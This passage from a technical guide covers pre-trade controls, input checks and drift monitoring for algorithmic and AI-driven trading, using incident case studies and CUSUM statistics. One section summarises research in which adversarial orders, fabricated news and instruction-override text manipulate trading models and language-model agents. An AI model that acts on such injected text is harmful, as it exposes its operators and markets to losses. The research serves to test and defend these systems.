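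The non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) expects national regulators to apply the same articles. It says that a market maker's quotes need pre-trade controls like any other order, and that a firm that omits a control because it doesn't suit how the firm trades should justify the omission in its self-assessment.

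Some firms use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional programs then turn into orders, often with no person in between. ESMA also wants firms to consider the risks of these signals when they design and set their limits. A collar applies the same check whether a neural network or a person chose the price, but a model that sometimes produces extreme outputs may justify a tighter collar.

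### Limits set too wide at Merrill Lynch

Because the rules let firms set their own limits, a firm can have every required control and still stop almost no orders. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes one example. Merrill Lynch set an order limit of 5 million shares for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order equal to 63 days of normal trading could pass. Limits for some other strategies were as high as 25 million shares, which the firm cut to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating.

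Merrill Lynch's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Shares of Anadarko Petroleum and Qualys, a software company, each fell 99% and recovered within seconds. Google's shares fell nearly 3% in less than a second. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC's announcement does not attribute the orders to machine learning.

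A wide limit saves a firm the trouble of releasing legitimate large orders, but the firm won't see the drawback until something goes wrong. Setting the limit as a fraction of each share's usual daily volume helps, since one number cannot suit both Google and a share that hardly trades. Firms can also count how often each limit blocks an order, as ESMA expects. If a limit has blocked nothing for a year, either the orders have been clean or the limit is too wide to be useful. Firms can't tell which from the count alone, but they can send a test order just above normal size to see how much room the limit leaves.

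### Warnings a trader could click through at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. The order system treated this as 58 million units of a share index worth about $7,684 each, and created a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks. Machine learning played no part in this mistake. The fullest account is the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

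The trader checked the size of the order in a field that needed the previous day's closing price from an outside feed. That feed was down, so the program used −1 as the price, multiplied it by 58 million units and displayed minus 58 million, which was close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader clicked "Execute".

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible at a time. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling through them, and did. One soft block was a $100 million limit on the value of the whole basket, which should have caught a $444 billion order. But this check also needed the missing price, so the warning showed only that the system could not find the basket's value, and it appeared at the bottom of the list.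 The check would have stopped the sale if the program had treated a missing price as a breach and refused the order.

The hard blocks stopped a large part of the basket. The FCA, which fined Citigroup separately, says the controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The Prudential Regulation Authority puts the amount let through at $196 billion.

So much seems to have got through because the hard limit for a single share was high, at $2 billion. On the FCA's figures, the 65 blocked orders averaged almost $4 billion each and the other 284 about $0.7 billion. The bank had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket in London, although its New York desk had used one for about nine years. Citigroup later cut the single-share limit to $250 million.

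The algorithm raised 284 alerts within seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The desk that normally monitored these alerts was on leave, and the person covering did not pass them on. Colleagues on the covering desk made enquiries and searched the newswires to find out why European prices were moving. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

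Further limits inside the algorithm suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion, and most of those suspensions seem to have come from the limit on message rate. This simple count of messages therefore did more to stop the orders than the people watching the alerts. Another control, which suspended an order if the share's price had moved 15% since the order arrived, stopped only eight orders. Citigroup had widened that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

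The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while checking a junior colleague's booking. The risk screen should have shown a long position of $1.075 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, or about $1.7 million a second. As at Knight Capital, almost all of that time passed after the first alarm. The two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total for weaknesses in its controls.

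A flash crash in the Nordic markets on the day of Citigroup's sales led ESMA to organise a review of pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. Under the briefing that followed, a hard block is one that no trader or trading desk can override, and traders must not get round it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks at lower thresholds. Overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, and several soft blocks at once should alert the monitoring staff. In Citigroup's case, retyping 58 million into the same wrong field would not have exposed the error, but having to enter the intended value in dollars might have.

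### Comparing the firm's records with someone else's

The trader noticed Citigroup's error on the risk screen by comparing the firm's position with the one they expected. Reconciliation automates this kind of comparison. It adds little or no delay to the order path, but it can't detect an error until the slower of the two records is updated.

A firm can first reconcile orders internally, wherever one program hands an order to another. If a parent order for 1,000 shares enters the router, its filled shares plus those in waiting child orders should never total more than 1,000. After ten child orders of 100 shares have filled, an eleventh is an error whatever its price. Knight Capital's router kept sending child orders because it no longer made this comparison. A router can make the comparison before sending each child order, so it also works as a pre-trade control. ESMA expects firms to check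 this running total and to apply size limits to both parent and child orders.

Missing orders may be just as harmful. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, and Citigroup arranged to buy and sell the same quantity in the closing auction. Each order exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit, so the exchange rejected both. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it and entered buy orders for 2 million shares in the auction with no price limit. They noticed the rejected sale only after the auction closed.

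The purchase pushed up the closing price, and when the price fell back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked correctly on each order. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup's alert system did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size. Comparing purchases with matching sales would have shown that half of the trade was missing.

The firm needs an outside record to check its fills and positions. Many exchanges offer a drop copy, a second stream of reports about the firm's orders and fills over a separate connection. The firm's clearing member, which settles its trades, keeps its own record of positions. Either can reveal the lost position update described earlier, but a backup of the firm's own database would not, because it would contain the same wrong number.

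The two streams never match perfectly at a given instant. If a firm has 50 fills a second and one stream runs 0.2 seconds behind the other, about ten fills will appear in only one of them at any moment. An alarm on the difference between the totals would go off constantly or need a wide tolerance. Matching each fill by its identification number, and raising an alarm when one stays unmatched for, say, a second, works better. The firm then finds a single missing fill within about a second, however busy the market is.

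A firm can record its position correctly and still value it wrongly. Profit attribution splits the firm's profit or loss by source, such as the gain from quoting, the cost of hedging and the effect of price moves on shares it holds. In the earlier example, the firm sold 10,000 shares at 500.1 pence and bought them back at 500.4, a loss of £30. The model valued the shares at 499.9, while the independent midpoint was 500.2.

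| Source of profit or loss | Using the model's price | Using the independent price |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting | +£20 | −£10 |
| Hedging | −£50 | −£20 |
| Total | −£30 | −£30 |

Both columns have the same total because the firm has closed the position, so its cash does not depend on how it values the shares. But the model's price makes the quoting look profitable and the hedging look terrible, so an engineer would probably investigate the hedging program first. The independent price shows that the hedge cost £20, or 0.2 pence a share, which is half the spread and the expected cost of buying at the ask. The rest of the loss came from the quoting, which should earn money. One such trade is weak evidence of a fault, because market makers normally lose on some quotes. But if the pattern repeats across 200 stocks, the firm should suspect its prices.

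### When an order cannot be taken back

Reconciliation finds a bad fill only after the firm already holds the resulting position. Nagaraj and Lee argue more generally that if a harmful action is irreversible, no monitoring or intervention while the system runs can lower the probability that it happens. That probability depends only on the hazard rate, the rate at which such actions occur.

If a disastrous order occurs at random, on average once in 1,000 trading days, the chance of at least one in a 250-day year is 1 − e^(−250/1,000), or about 22%. A monitor that detects the order in a microsecond may help the firm limit what follows, but it doesn't change that chance. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention, which lowers the hazard rate itself, can reduce it.

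The result rests on strong assumptions. One version assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. The other assumes "commit-exogeneity", which in effect means that the controller cannot influence the action's arrival. If no runtime control can affect the action, it follows almost immediately that none can affect its probability. The mathematics is useful mainly for separating controls that can lower the probability from controls that can only limit the damage.

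An order gate does not fit the assumption, because it holds each order until the check is finished and can block it. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms it therefore counts as prevention, even though it runs in real time and may apply the same limits as a monitor. A gateway with a $2 million limit, for example, stops an order that a dashboard with the same limit would only report. If the gate blocks 90% of disastrous orders, the rate falls to one in 10,000 days and the yearly chance to about 2.5%. The result therefore gives no reason to doubt automated checks on orders, but it gives a strong reason to run them before orders reach the market.

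Monitoring is also more useful in trading than the result might suggest, because most trading disasters consist of many fills. A monitor that stops a program after its 50th bad order cannot undo those orders, but it prevents further ones. It cannot limit the damage only when a single action can do all of it.

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 by its own account. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes the incident and adds that the agent had been running for less than three days and had instructions to "make no mistakes". Although this was a payment rather than an order on an exchange, and the agent wasn't trading through a brokerage account, a cap on the size of each transfer would have blocked it, whatever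 led the agent to choose that amount. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that offers accounts for AI agents, lets customers cap trade size.

A cap on the size of single orders also gives a monitor time to stop a fault before it does all its damage. Under the $100,000 cap, a faulty program that would have sent one $5 million order has to send 50 smaller ones, which takes half a second. If a monitor detects the fault and stops the program within a tenth of a second, only about ten of them reach the market.

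## Checking market data and news before the model acts on them

A model given a wrong input usually produces a plausible order, which price or size limits will let through. Checking the input can stop the error before the model acts on it. If an input fails the check, the firm can widen its quotes, withdraw them or switch to another feed. Widening keeps the firm in the market but leaves it exposed to large errors, and switching helps only if the second feed does not have the same fault.

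### How old a price may be

An exchange stamps each message with the time it was sent, and the firm records when it arrived. The difference is the travel time plus any disagreement between the two clocks. If the difference is normally 20 microseconds, a reading of 5 milliseconds means the data are late, and a negative reading means a clock is wrong.

The age limit for data should depend on how quickly the price can move. Suppose the 500-pence share in the earlier example has a daily standard deviation of 1.5%. Random price moves grow roughly with the square root of time, and a London trading day has 30,600 seconds, so the standard deviation over one second is about 0.043 pence. The market maker quotes 0.2 pence either side of its estimate. To keep a move of three standard deviations within that margin, it needs data less than about 2.4 seconds old. If volatility rises tenfold after some news,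 the limit falls a hundredfold, to 24 milliseconds. Even that limit protects only against ordinary moves, because faster traders exploit outdated quotes just after the price jumps.

If no messages arrive, the firm has no timestamps to compare. Many exchanges send regular "heartbeat" messages on quiet streams, so a program can raise an alarm when several in a row are missing. The program can also widen the firm's quotes as the data age and withdraw them when the data reach the maximum allowed age.

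### A feed that falls behind in a burst

Suppose the firm's software can process 400,000 messages a second and normally receives 50,000. Then news breaks, and for two seconds the exchange sends 500,000 messages a second while the share price falls steadily from 500.2 pence to 496.2. A queue builds. By the end of the burst, the software has processed 800,000 of the million messages, so it is working on data from 0.4 seconds earlier. The model is therefore using a price of 497.0 pence, which is 0.8 pence too high.

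All of these messages are genuine. Their sequence numbers have no gaps, and each price is a small step from the last. But from half a second into the burst, the firm's bid is above the true midpoint. It stays there for almost two seconds because the queue takes time to clear after the burst ends. During that time, anyone who sells to the firm gains at its expense.

The timestamp check may miss this delay. If the firm's network card stamps each message on arrival, before it joins the queue, the difference between the two timestamps stays at 20 microseconds throughout. The firm needs to measure the age of the price when the model reads it. With a limit of 50 milliseconds on that age, the firm would withdraw its quotes a quarter of a second into the burst, when the estimate was only 0.1 pence too high.

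A backup feed that runs through the same software would fall behind too. The program could instead discard the queue and load the latest price for each share. This corrects the price but makes any feature that counts messages, such as the volume traded in the last second, inaccurate until its time window no longer includes the discarded period.

### Missing messages and impossible values

Exchanges number the messages in each stream, so if message 1,004 follows message 1,002, one is missing. If the missing message cancelled 50,000 shares at the best bid, the firm's copy of the order book will show demand that no longer exists, possibly for the rest of the day. Any gap is an error, so the firm only has to choose how long to wait for the missing message. Exchanges often send two copies of a stream, and the second may fill the gap within microseconds. If it does not, the firm should withdraw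 its quotes in every share on that stream until it has loaded a fresh copy of the book.

Some values break a market rule, such as a price between two permitted steps or a bid above the ask on one exchange during normal trading. The program can reject these without statistics. It should not reject a value merely because it has never occurred before, since American oil futures traded below zero for the first time in April 2020.

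A frozen value breaks no rule, so a check for one has to depend on how often the value normally changes. If a share's midpoint changes about once a second at random, the chance that it stays still for 10 seconds is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Across 200 shares, a 10-second limit would cause about 280 false alarms a day. A 20-second limit would cut this to about one every 80 trading days.

Checking the 200 shares together lets the program detect a frozen feed 200 times sooner, with the same false alarm rate. The shares produce about 200 changes a second in total, so a tenth of a second without any change is as unlikely as 20 seconds without a change in one share. This works only when the whole feed freezes. Real price changes also come in clusters, so the firm should set the limit from its own records rather than this formula.

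### Comparing feeds and features

An independent source can reveal errors that look normal within a single feed. According to BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE fixes issue that showed 99% drops, triggered trading halts* (2024), the S&P 500 index stopped updating for about an hour on 30 May 2024 because its provider had trouble sending it out. Prices for the individual shares were unaffected, so a firm could have recalculated the index from them and seen that the published value was out of date.

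Two correct feeds still differ briefly because their messages arrive at different times, so the threshold for flagging a difference needs both a size and a duration. If the midpoints on two exchanges rarely differ by more than 0.2 pence for longer than 10 milliseconds, a difference of 0.5 pence that lasts 100 milliseconds is suspicious. Comparing two feeds doesn't show which is wrong, but the program can widen its quote by basing its bid on the lower price and its ask on the higher one. With three feeds, it can use the middle price, which a single faulty feed can't push outside the range of the other two.

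The last check compares the features the model receives in live trading with those used to train it. Engineers often write separate code for the two, and the definitions can come to differ. For example, the training code might measure the balance of buy and sell orders at the end of each second, while the live code measures it after every message.

The firm can find such differences by storing the live features, running the training code on the same raw messages and comparing the two sets of features one by one. They should agree to within rounding error, so the threshold can be very tight. Statistical tests for drift instead detect changes in the market itself. If the features disagree, the firm can return to an earlier version of the model or calculate prices without the faulty feature. Switching feeds would not help, because the raw data are correct.

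### Why monitors that share a feed share its errors

A firm's price collar, loss limit and order monitor may all take their prices from one feed. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of missing an error through its own weaknesses, independently of the others, and a 1% chance that the feed is wrong in a way that hides the error from all of them. One check misses 10.9% of errors, three together miss 1.1%, and a hundred still miss 1%. Nagaraj and Lee call this kind of lower bound a non-diversifiable detection floor. If the firm moves one of the three checks to an independent feed of the same quality, the share of errors missed falls to about 0.2%.

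Feeds from two suppliers are not independent if both relay the same source. Some market data have only one official source, so any error in it reaches every firm.

### The NYSE price-band fault of 3 June 2024

American exchanges keep trades in each share within a price band and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. According to an SEC order, a single processor calculates the band from the share's average trade price over the previous five minutes and sends it to the market. The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA) runs the processor for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE).

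On 3 June 2024, the CTA had a problem with its price bands between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m. It said a new software release might be to blame (quoted in The Stack, 2024), and gave no indication that machine learning was involved. The unnecessary trading pauses began shortly before 9:45. Trading in the restaurant chain Chipotle stopped for 37 minutes when its shares were down just 1.2%. The CTA listed 40 potentially affected symbols (Lewiston Tribune, 2024).

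At about 9:50, roughly a dozen trades in Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares appeared at $185.10, down 99.97% from the previous close of $627,400. The cause is less clear. In a post reproduced by Markets Media, Joe Saluzzi, co-founder of the broker Themis Trading, objected that wrong price bands could not explain how the trades got past all the better-priced orders.

A comparison with a related share would have shown immediately that the price was wrong. Each class A share converts into 1,500 class B shares, so $185.10 implied a class B price of about 12 cents. The class B shares were not on the CTA's list. A firm could also have checked the bands by averaging the last five minutes of trades and applying the published percentages.

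The CTA solved the problem by switching to its second data centre, which was still running the previous version of the software. If it had installed the new release at both sites, the backup would probably have had the same fault.

The wrong price also led people to make real trades at bad prices. Some customers of the broker Interactive Brokers placed orders to buy Berkshire shares during the pause, apparently expecting to pay about $185. When trading resumed at 11:35:54, the price was $648,000, and it rose to $741,971 in the next 98 seconds. Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024) reports a company loss of about $48 million, after it took over many of the trades from its customers. The company was seeking compensation when it gave this account, but the episode still shows a limit of input checks, because the $741,971 price was a genuine trade and a check that looks only for false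 data should have accepted it.

NYSE and the other exchanges refused the broker's request to cancel the high-priced trades. In a letter to the SEC, Interactive Brokers (2024) says that exchange rules give exchanges no discretion to review a trade as clearly erroneous if it took place within the published band. A firm that trades on bad data therefore can't rely on an exchange to cancel the trades.

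### False headlines

News is harder to check than prices, because a false report can arrive on time, in the right format and from a familiar source. On the morning of 7 April 2025, American shares were falling over President Trump's new tariffs. An X account with fewer than 700 followers then posted that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause. This was apparently a misreading of a remark Hassett had made earlier that morning, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025).

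Within two minutes, an X account called Walter Bloomberg, which had 850,000 followers and no connection with Bloomberg News, repeated the claim. Commentators discussed it on the television channel CNBC, and Reuters published a headline that cited CNBC. The White House then denied the report. Between 10:08 and 10:18, the market's total value swung by $2.4 trillion, according to Dow Jones figures in GBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion dollar market swings* (2025). Axios describes an 8% swing over about 30 minutes.

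A rule requiring two or three sources before trading might not have helped, because the reports from Walter Bloomberg, CNBC and Reuters all seem to go back to the same misreading, and Reuters was citing CNBC. Counting outlets works only if the program can trace where each one got its information. PolitiFact notes that a market website warned at 10:14 that the source was unclear, but the swing had started six minutes earlier.

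*The false tariff headline that sent stocks on a $2 trillion ride* (Pitcher and Simonetti, 2025) points to high-frequency trading programs that react to headlines within seconds. It is not publicly known how much of the buying came from these programs or whether any of them used a language model. CNBC's presenters were trying to explain a rally that had already begun, so some of the first buyers, whether people or programs, had got the news elsewhere.

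An earlier false headline moved the market even faster. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) attributes the fall to automated systems, but its experiments are simulations and cannot show who sold in 2013. Any programs that did react would have been much simpler than today's language models.

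A market maker can't wait several minutes to find out whether a headline is true, because if it is, other traders will exploit the firm's old quotes. But the firm can widen or withdraw its quotes immediately, before it knows whether the headline is true. It can wait to buy or sell on the headline until the original source confirms it, which for the tariff report was the White House. The firm can also cap how far any single news item may move the model's price estimate.

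### Attacks on order-book models

Researchers have deliberately corrupted the inputs of trading models to see how the errors spread. For an early example, *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained simple models on Nasdaq order books from 2019. The models predicted whether Ford, General Electric or Nvidia shares would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. They were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

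The researchers then added orders to the recorded books, optimised to mislead the model. Orders worth about $24,000 reduced one neural network's accuracy on Ford from 36.6% to 7.2%, although they added only 0.4% to the shares on the book. Random orders with a budget of more than $2 million reduced accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. A firm that tests its model only with random noise could therefore greatly underestimate the worst case.

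That attack was unrealistic because it required knowledge of both the model and the future order book. In a more practical version, the attacker used past data and a different model to prepare a fixed pattern of orders. This pattern made an LSTM give the attacker's chosen answer in up to 40% of the Ford cases tested, all of which the LSTM had previously got right. Nvidia was much harder to attack, probably because its shares cost about 20 times as much, so added orders changed the input in larger steps. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) also found that small changes to the data stream could mislead three prediction models.

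In Goldblum and colleagues' tests, other traders could not respond to the added orders, and the models lacked the order limits of a real trading system. Still, the basic input checks would have accepted the added orders, because they contained no impossible values and left no gap in the sequence.

### Attacks on language-model trading agents

Recent experiments test agents built from language models, which read news and prices and choose trades. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed prices from one October for about 100 Nasdaq shares. Each agent started with $5,000 and paid no trading costs. One type of agent chose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence.

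| Corrupted input | Agent | Return without corruption | Return with corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Chooses its own steps | 11.6% | 5.3% |
| Holding always shown as zero | Chooses its own steps | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| Holding always shown as positive | Fixed sequence | 0.9% | −61% |

In the second row, the agent wrongly treated its holding in one company as zero and kept buying shares. It made money because the price rose, so profit alone doesn't show that a system is working correctly. In the third row, the agent kept selling shares it no longer had and built up a large short position in a rising market. Comparing the agent's assumed holdings with an independent record would have revealed both errors.

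Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed-sequence agent partly resisted fake news because it still returned 5.8%, "close to the clean baseline". But in the paper's other tests, that agent returned only about 1% without corruption, so the comparison is doubtful. The exact returns also mean little because they are based on one month of prices.

The researchers also fed an agent false prices that showed Microsoft down 61% and Apple down 60%. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the false prices recovered and it sold everything, but the day after that it still counted nine Apple shares among its holdings. A second price feed would have exposed the false prices before the first purchase.

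*Fake News, Real Crashes* measures how often text alone changes a decision. Wang and Saxena tested an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, on 15 American shares. Fabricated news changed 62% of its decisions, and text that tried to override its instructions changed 14%. Without any added text, none of 150 repeated decisions changed. Two short false reports, one that a chief executive had been arrested and one that a finance chief had admitted inflating revenue, changed the decision on every share in every run.

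A report's wording mattered more than its claim. Removing a named source or a sign of urgency could cut the report's success rate from 100% to zero without changing the claim. The agent's existing plan also mattered, as a panel of false technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to do nothing, but only 12% when it had been about to buy. A firm that tests its news checks in only one of these situations could get a very misleading result.

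A larger model did not solve the problem. GPT-4o ignored some kinds of false text completely, but false factual reports still changed 93% of its decisions, and GPT-5 was no better. Arranging several agents in a hierarchy reduced the attack's success rate to 9%, but the rate was still 74% when they debated as equals. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* that some arrangements of agents reduce the effect of false social-media posts. Wang and Saxena did not test their agents in a live market, and they counted any change in the action or the number of shares as a success, however little it would have cost.

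In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena tested newer models on real hoaxes. DeepSeek's model sold in response to the 2013 AP post in 99% of decisions, while an OpenAI model nearly always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Google's Gemini sold in 96% of decisions when the post referred to "the President", but in only 28% when it named Barack Obama. In most of its other replies to the version naming Obama, Gemini mentioned the 2013 hack or called the post a hoax. Its training data apparently included the event, so a firm that tests its system with famous hoaxes may overestimate how well the system would handle a new one.

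The researchers then put 400 simulated agents in a market for one share. Each agent decided once every four minutes, far too slowly for high-frequency trading. A single fake headline made the price fall by almost 10%, compared with 0.1% without the agents. The price fell by at least 5% in every run with this shared four-minute cycle, but in only 13% of runs when each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes.

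Requiring a second source before an agent could act on the simulated headline removed all of the agents' effect, but only because the headline never had a second source. When the check wrongly passed the headline to half of the agents, as might happen if a second outlet copied the first, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

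## Detecting that a model's predictions have degraded

A model can receive sound data, send orders that pass every limit and still lose money because its predictions have become worse. The market may have changed since training, or a new version may contain a mistake that no input check covers. To detect this, a monitor has to compare the model's predictions with later prices. Even a profitable short-term model can be wrong almost half the time, so the monitor has to combine evidence from many predictions. The number it needs determines whether it can raise the alarm in time.

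### What to watch

The quickest check compares the model's estimate with a simple reference. For a market maker, this could be the midpoint on another exchange or an average of recent trade prices. In the earlier example, a wrongly mapped index future put the model's estimate 0.3 pence below the midpoint on exchange B. If the gap between the two normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 pence, three or four readings are enough to show that something is wrong. A model must sometimes disagree with the reference to be useful, but the disagreements should be brief and go in both directions. The reference must not use the suspect input.

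The firm can also monitor how often the model makes each prediction. A model that predicts whether each share will rise or fall might normally predict a rise half the time. If the proportion climbs to 60% and stays there, either the model or the market has changed. Because this check doesn't use outcomes, it can start immediately but can't show whether the new predictions are right. For example, a model that is working properly should predict more rises on a day when shares rise steadily.

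A calibration check compares the model's probabilities with what happens. When the model gives a 60% chance of a rise, the price should rise about 60% of the time. If it rises only 55% of the time, the model is overconfident, and a program that sizes its orders by those probabilities will trade too much. The firm has to wait for each outcome, but it can use every forecast, including those that never led to a trade.

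Markouts compare the price of each trade with a later price, and can reveal errors that calibration checks miss. Other traders seek out a market maker's wrong prices, so a model can be well calibrated over all its forecasts but perform poorly on the small fraction that end in fills. As with profit attribution, the later price should come from a source outside the model.

### How the CUSUM test works

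The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive readings and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, according to *SPC slides 7*, a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean. Older control charts tested each reading alone, which works for a large, sudden shift but ignores the recent readings that would reveal a small, persistent one.

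Suppose a healthy model's markouts average +0.1 tick, where a tick is the smallest step in the share's price. A fault lowers the average to −0.1 tick, and the standard deviation is 1 tick in both cases. The healthy model loses money on 46% of its fills and the faulty one on 54%, so a single fill is not enough to tell them apart.

The test scores each fill as Nagaraj and Lee's monitor does, by the log of its likelihood under the fault over its likelihood in normal running. If the markouts follow a normal distribution, this comes to:

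score = (faulty mean − healthy mean) ÷ variance × (markout − midpoint of the two means)

Here the difference between the means is −0.2, the variance is 1 and the midpoint is zero, so the score is simply −0.2 times the markout. A loss of 1 tick adds 0.2 to the total, and a gain of 1 tick subtracts 0.2. The total never goes below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score)

| Fill | Markout (ticks) | Score | Total |
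|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | +0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −1.5 | +0.30 | 0.46 |
| 4 | +0.6 | −0.12 | 0.34 |
| 5 | −2.1 | +0.42 | 0.76 |

The floor at zero keeps good results from hiding later bad ones. When the model is working normally, the score averages −0.02 per fill. Without the floor, an hour of healthy trading at 50 fills a second would take the total to −3,600, and after a fault began, the total would take another hour to climb back to zero.

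Finally, the firm can set the threshold at log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, to average at least a million fills between false alarms. Once the fault begins, the score averages +0.02 a fill, so the total takes about 690 fills to reach the threshold. That is 14 seconds at 50 fills a second, or 11.5 hours at one fill a minute, which is longer than a London trading day. The delay varies between faults, with a standard deviation of about 260 fills.

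### Why a stricter threshold costs so little

A total of 13.8 means that the recent fills are a million times as likely under the fault as in normal running. A healthy model can produce such a sequence by chance, but the probability that one starts at any given fill is at most one in a million. Raising the threshold by 1 multiplies the guaranteed time between false alarms by about 2.7 and adds only 50 fills to the delay. Nagaraj and Lee's formula likewise gives an expected delay of roughly log(T) ÷ D readings, where T is the average number of readings between false alarms and D is the information in each reading, which is 0.02 here.

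No other test can do much better than the CUSUM. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged a rule by its average delay in the worst case, when the fault starts just after an unhelpful run of readings. He proposed simple rules that are asymptotically optimal by this measure, meaning that their delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same measure. Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, used a less severe measure, the average delay when no false alarm has come before the fault, and found an almost optimal rule for it.

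The log rule also overestimates how often false alarms occur. A closer textbook approximation defines b as the threshold plus 1.166 times the shift, measured in standard deviations. The average number of readings between false alarms is then about (e^b − b − 1) ÷ D, and the delay is about (b − 1) ÷ D. With a threshold of 13.8, false alarms are about 63 million fills apart rather than one million. A firm that wants one false alarm per million fills can lower the threshold to about 9.7 and detect the fault in roughly 445 fills. Simulating the test on the firm's own records is safer than relying on either formula.

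Most of this theory fixes the false alarm rate and then minimises the delay. A trading firm often has the opposite problem, because its loss limit sets the longest delay it can accept. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) examines the reversed problem, minimising false alarms for a required delay. Suppose the time available is 20 seconds, and the firm measures markouts after 10 seconds and takes 1 second to react. That leaves 9 seconds, or 450 fills, and by the closer approximation the best threshold gives one false alarm about every six hours. If the firm measured markouts after 15 seconds instead, only 200 fills would remain, and it would get a false alarm every two and a half minutes.

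### Small faults take longer and can cost more

The table shows how the delay depends on the size of the fault, under the log rule with one false alarm per million fills and a separate test tuned to each size. The last column is the profit lost before the alarm for each share in a fill, calculated as the fall in the markout times the number of fills.

| Fall in mean markout | Fills needed | At 50 a second | At one a minute | Lost profit per share |
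|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tick | 28 | 0.6 s | 28 min | 28 ticks |
| 0.5 tick | 111 | 2.2 s | 1.8 h | 55 ticks |
| 0.2 tick | 690 | 14 s | 11.5 h | 138 ticks |
| 0.1 tick | 2,760 | 55 s | 46 h | 276 ticks |

Halving the fault halves the loss on each fill but quadruples the number of fills before detection, so the total loss doubles. A slight deterioration can therefore cost more than an obvious one, although it gives people more time to respond. Detecting the most extreme errors hardly requires a CUSUM. In the earlier mispricing example, the markout falls by 0.3 pence, while a share's price typically moves about 0.04 pence in a second, so a few one-second markouts would reveal the error.

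The firm doesn't know in advance how large a fault will be. A test tuned to a fall of 0.2 tick takes about 77 fills to detect a fall of 1 tick, compared with 28 for a test tuned to 1 tick. The 0.2-tick test does worse with a fall of 0.1 tick, which puts the mean midway between its normal level and the level the test is tuned to detect. The test's running total then has no upward trend and reaches the threshold only by chance, after about 4,900 fills on average. The firm can cover the range of fault sizes by running three tests tuned to different sizes. To keep the same total rate of false alarms, it has to raise each threshold by log(3), which adds about 55 fills to the time needed to detect a 0.2-tick fall.

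### How many tests to run

A firm that monitors five signals for each of 200 shares runs 1,000 tests. If each test produced one false alarm per million readings, the firm would get 1,000 times as many false alarms as it would from a single test. To keep the total at the single-test level, the firm has to limit each test to one false alarm per billion readings. This raises the threshold from 13.8 to 20.7, so detecting the 0.2-tick fault takes about 1,040 readings instead of 690, an increase of only about 50%.

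Dividing the fills among separate tests slows detection. If the 50 fills a second are spread evenly over 200 shares, each share gets one every four seconds, and its test takes about 46 minutes to collect the 690 fills it needs. A combined test on all the fills would take 14 seconds to detect a fault that affects every share. But if the fault affects only one share, the average over all 200 hardly changes and the combined test will probably miss it. Firms therefore need tests at both levels, and perhaps for groups in between, such as all the shares that use one model input.

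For staff, the time between false alarms matters more than the number of fills between them. At 50 fills a second, a London trading day has 1.53 million fills, so one false alarm per million fills would mean about three every two days. At one fill a minute, it would mean one in almost eight years. A slow desk can therefore accept a higher false-alarm rate, such as one per 10,000 fills, which is still only about one a month. This shortens the delay in detecting the 0.2-tick fault from 11.5 hours to 7.7.

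### The wait for outcomes

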